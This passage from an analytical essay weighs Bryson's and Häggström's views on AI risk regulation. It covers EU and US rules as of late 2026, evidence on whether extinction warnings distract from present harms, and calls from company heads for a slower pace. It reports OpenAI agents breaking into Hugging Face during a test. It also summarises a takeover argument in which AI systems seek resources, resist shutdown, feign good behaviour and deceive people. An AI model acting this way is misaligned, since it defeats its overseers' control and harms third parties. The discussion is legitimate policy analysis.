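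Backovsky and Bryson's proposal for an international AI agency counts against reading Bryson as saying that existing institutions are enough. It also resembles a proposal that Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had made on 22 May 2023 in a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted an international authority to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, with existential risk as its main concern. Backovsky and Bryson's agency would have a broader purpose. It would also help countries put AI to ordinary use, as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps them use nuclear technology in medicine and agriculture.

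Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the comparison to hold. Backovsky and Bryson answered the common objection that software is harder to track than uranium by pointing out that AI runs on physical machines. These need space, energy and advanced chips, and the United States already restricts the export of those chips. Tegmark likewise thought that computing power was the easiest thing to regulate. The argument is convincing for training, which takes enormous data centres, but less so for finished models, which are files that people can copy and run on far fewer chips.

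Bryson's two positions are compatible if she means that ordinary law works where a government is willing and able to enforce it, as may be the case in the EU. No comparable authority covers the whole world, and a danger that could spread from any country needs one. The Global Partnership on AI joined with the OECD in 2024, which reduced the number of competing bodies but did not create any inspectors.

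### The rules in late 2026

The EU has delayed the part of the AI Act that most resembles ordinary product law. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amending regulation moved the deadline for high-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need safety checks has until August 2028. The maker of the hiring program in the example above can therefore keep selling it until December 2027 without meeting the new duties.

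The same reform eased some requirements for smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only gained time.

The delay did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than a set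 amount of computation.

These duties, set by the law Bryson praises as boring, cover loss of control, the danger the signatories warned about. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists it as one of four risks they must assess. The others are cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both appeals, led one of the groups that drafted the code.

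The Act generally exempts research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market, which leaves a gap. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will cross the computation threshold, and the code asks for risk assessments during development. But the legal duties still depend on whether the developer intends to supply the European market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no sale to Hugging Face.

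American states have instead written laws aimed at catastrophic risk from the start. Most of the details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audits.

| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
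| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers there must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, a use that product law tends to miss. The methods are familiar from finance and aviation, so Bryson could fairly say that even these laws borrow from older ones. But the laws apply because of what a model might do, which is how the signatories classify the problem.

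The penalties are modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Arnold & Porter (November 2026) describe in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.

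Bryson asked for outside audits in April 2023, but in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* she wrote that recommendations and soft law had "not proved adequate to date". A company that broke the accord would pay no fine.

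## Whether the warnings distracted from real harms

On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out, Bryson posted about it on Twitter. Häggström's reference list gives the opening words of her post as "The letter was published to coincide with". A sentence in DW's 30 May report starts with the same seven words and then names the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials coordinate policy. The council was meeting in Sweden that week, and journalists expected it to discuss AI regulation. Bryson was almost certainly quoting or paraphrasing DW.

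Häggström reads Bryson's post as suggesting that people warn about AI catastrophe "with the express purpose of distracting from the real issues". That is a much stronger claim than noting that the statement and the meeting fell in the same week. The timing doesn't show that the Center for AI Safety picked the date because of the meeting, or that it wanted to deflect regulation.

### The date

DW's phrase "published to coincide" implies a plan, but its journalists cited no source for one. They compiled their article from agency reports, including one by Reuters, which wrote only that the dates coincided. The Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses 'extinction' risk, top AI CEOs and experts warn* kept that more cautious wording. An editor in a hurry could easily change "coincided with" to "published to coincide with" without any new information.

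A week after the statement's release, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* described its reception but gave no reason for the date. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The center may also have chosen 30 May simply because it was the first working day after a long holiday weekend in the United States. If the center did have the meeting in mind, that would be normal for an advocacy group, since officials and reporters pay most attention to a subject during a meeting about it.

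Bryson's suspicion was plausible, because business groups did use the council to oppose European AI rules. In March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the council's co-chairs that the EU's approach could threaten the competitiveness of Europe's digital market. But the Chamber made an ordinary argument about competitiveness, and nothing connects its letter to the Center for AI Safety.

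### What OpenAI wanted from Brussels

Better evidence about motives appeared three weeks after Bryson's post. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act left that amendment out.

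OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Still, the company was privately asking for lighter rules while its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world's capitals calling for regulation. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then backed down.

These documents show that a prominent signatory wanted less regulation, but not that it used warnings of extinction to achieve this. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI argued that risk depends on how people use a model. Haataja and Bryson took much the same view in 2023. The extinction warnings support the opposite view, because a model that is dangerous in itself gives regulators a reason to impose on its developer the duties OpenAI had been trying to avoid.

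A more plausible suspicion is that AI companies welcome rules for systems they haven't built yet and resist rules for the products they sell now. Altman told the US Congress in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems, which fits that pattern. So does the headline "Big Tech Wants AI Regulation — So Long as Users Bear the Brunt", from a June Bloomberg article that Bryson's CV lists as quoting her.

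Even so, the Center for AI Safety wrote the statement, and the company heads were only a few of the signatories. In the same newsletter, the Center backed a proposal to make developers liable for harm their systems cause. The proposal came from the AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the industry. An organisation trying to protect AI companies from the law would be unlikely to support it. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed the statement, but regretted it almost at once. On 1 June he resolved not to sign group statements, though he still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about (Schneier 2023, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*).

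Häggström's label of "conspiracy theory" is therefore partly fair. If Bryson meant that the organisers timed the statement to deflect regulation, she was alleging a hidden purpose without evidence. But the label also suggests that the idea was absurd, and Time's documents show that at least one company's private lobbying conflicted with its public appeals. Häggström doesn't discuss those documents, though he concedes that the heads of the leading labs "pay at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead.

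### Tests of the distraction claim

A warning can distract people even if everyone who signs it is sincere. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the pause letter's focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The editors of *Nature* and many others said similar things in the summer of 2023.

Häggström points out that warnings of extinction need not distract from present harms such as bias. If total attention to AI's effects on society were fixed, more for extinction would mean less for bias, but the warnings may increase the total, and some of the increase may go to bias. He adds that the complaint is one-sided, since people who work on existential risk rarely ask those who work on present harms to be quiet.

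*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the causal steps in the complaint. One version is that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts hype and investment and so draws attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, someone would still have to show that the money led regulators to neglect those harms.

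In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, whose analysis Häggström cites, looked for signs that present harms were being neglected. He compared several indicators from before and after that spring's publicity: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, and grants to organisations that work on present harms. Most held steady or rose. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

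Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to tell apart from zero. These estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news. The grants are also weak evidence, because foundations take months to decide and may have done so before the letters appeared.

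In an experiment described in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* (2023), Daniel Friedrich asked students about AI safety and AI bias, varying which came first. He summarised the results in *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*. Among 82 respondents, those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias (a correlation of 0.28). Students asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it.

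Friedrich ran this study as a four-week course project, and it is weak evidence. He compared three attitudes in both directions, and only the effect on policy support was statistically significant. Even if question order had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test. The two political scientists, based in Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes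 were, or how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows Hoes and Gilardi's estimates of how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
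|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 increase remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The 0.42 drop in Study 2 is the one result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P of 0.051. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger but had no British participants, so the experiments don't entirely rule out an effect in Britain. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

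The Zurich experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the distraction claim as simply false, because a participant can rate every danger as extremely serious, but a parliamentary committee can't use the same day to discuss both extinction and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

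### Lawmakers' time

Bryson was mainly concerned about the warnings distracting regulators, and the evidence on this is thin. The warnings did reach governments. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the extinction statement by saying that his government was "looking very carefully at this". At the AI Safety Summit he hosted that November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias. But a few days before the summit, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers.

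Friedrich thinks the pause letter possibly sped up the EU's AI Act, because it prompted a group of members of the European Parliament to write their own letter, even though they were sceptical of its talk of existential risk. The Future of Life Institute celebrated the Act's progress in the same May 2023 newsletter that reported the extinction warnings. In 2026, however, the EU postponed its rules for hiring software but not those for general-purpose models. Late technical standards and complaints about cost explain the delay better than fear of extinction does, though Bryson could point out that it looks like the displacement she predicted.

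There is little sign that existential risk has dominated the agenda since the warnings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Without a similar survey from before 2023, nobody can tell whether the warnings changed that order. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Messages with so little lasting effect on the public are unlikely to have displaced much else, but a few officials could still have taken them very seriously.

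A proper test would compare committee hearings, officials' hours and enforcement budgets before and after the spring of 2023. Even that would not settle whether any shift was a mistake, because lawmakers ought to spend some of their time on extinction if it is a real possibility.

### Whether the threat is real

Bryson's best-known remark on that question concerned only poisons used as weapons. In June 2023, the news agency AFP described an experiment in which scientists altered a drug-discovery AI to look for harmful molecules, and it produced 40,000 potential poisons in under six hours. Bryson said she could imagine someone finding a way to spread a poison like anthrax more quickly. "But it's not an existential threat," she added, in the version Prothom Alo published as *Will AI really destroy humanity?* "It's just a horrible, awful weapon."

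Bryson was right about the anthrax attack she was discussing. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much of it the attacker can spread. The Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on Artificial Intelligence in international media* (2023) changed the example to spreading diseases and summarized her view as being that AI is a powerful weapon, not an existential threat, and needs monitoring and regulation. A contagious engineered virus is a harder case than anthrax because it would keep spreading after the attacker stopped. Neither version of the remark addresses an AI system that escapes human control, which is what many signatories feared most.

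Häggström's argument for that danger has three premises: people could build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, they could do so fairly soon, and the machine may pursue something that conflicts with human welfare unless its makers take great care over its goals.

He supports the first premise by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence by blind trial and error and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. For the last premise, he relies on two ideas from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The other is that most final goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve its goal. A system that understood this might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction.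 It wouldn't need a robot body, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

Häggström admits that nobody has strictly proved the premise about goals. Almost any goal is possible, but that doesn't show that a dangerous one is likely, since developers choose the training and can test the results. Schneier borrows a different objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that people will see the trouble coming because weaker, merely unpleasant machines will be built before a truly dangerous one. OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 is arguably such an early warning, but it also supports Häggström, because the company had failed to control its own agents.

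Bryson's view that AI is an artefact doesn't refute any of the three premises. An artefact can fail in ways its makers didn't want, as when a bridge collapses, regardless of who is to blame.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics dismiss the danger too quickly, even if it is improbable. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he disputes the *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He applies a basic principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Calling the risk speculative doesn't justify ignoring it, because a speculative risk may still be well above 0.1%.

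On its own, the principle would let anyone invent a terrible story and demand attention for it, so there has to be some evidence that the probability is not negligible. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI. Such figures are opinions and could be badly wrong, but even if the true risk were fifty times lower, it would still be the 0.1% in the example. Price's argument justifies studying the danger and taking precautions, though it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on it compared with, say, enforcing the law on biased hiring.

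In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) offer an alternative closer to Bryson's view. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the 2017 study of bias in language with her. The three argue that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. This is a reason to watch the companies closely, but it doesn't exclude Häggström's scenario, because people can control a technology badly and then lose control of it.

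### Company heads ask for a slower pace

Häggström's premise about timing looks much stronger in late 2026 than it did in 2023. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Häggström had considered the ability to do AI research especially important because it could speed up all further progress. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. These results don't show that such systems will have dangerous goals, but critics can no longer rely on the systems being far off.

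The companies' position has also changed. In 2023 their chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and Anthropic released a record-breaking model that month.

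David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance when large companies support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks and Bryson both distrust companies that warn about their own products, but he fears the warnings will lead to too much regulation, while she fears they will lead to too little. Both could be right if the rules were expensive for newcomers and easy for the largest companies to follow.

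However, Amodei's plan is hard to describe as a distraction from regulation, because it includes the outside scrutiny that Bryson asked for in April 2023 and would give the government power over Anthropic's own training. Anthropic may well gain from the plan, but the measures may still be good. A vote on a bill would make it clearer how much the companies' support is worth. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three proposals before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.
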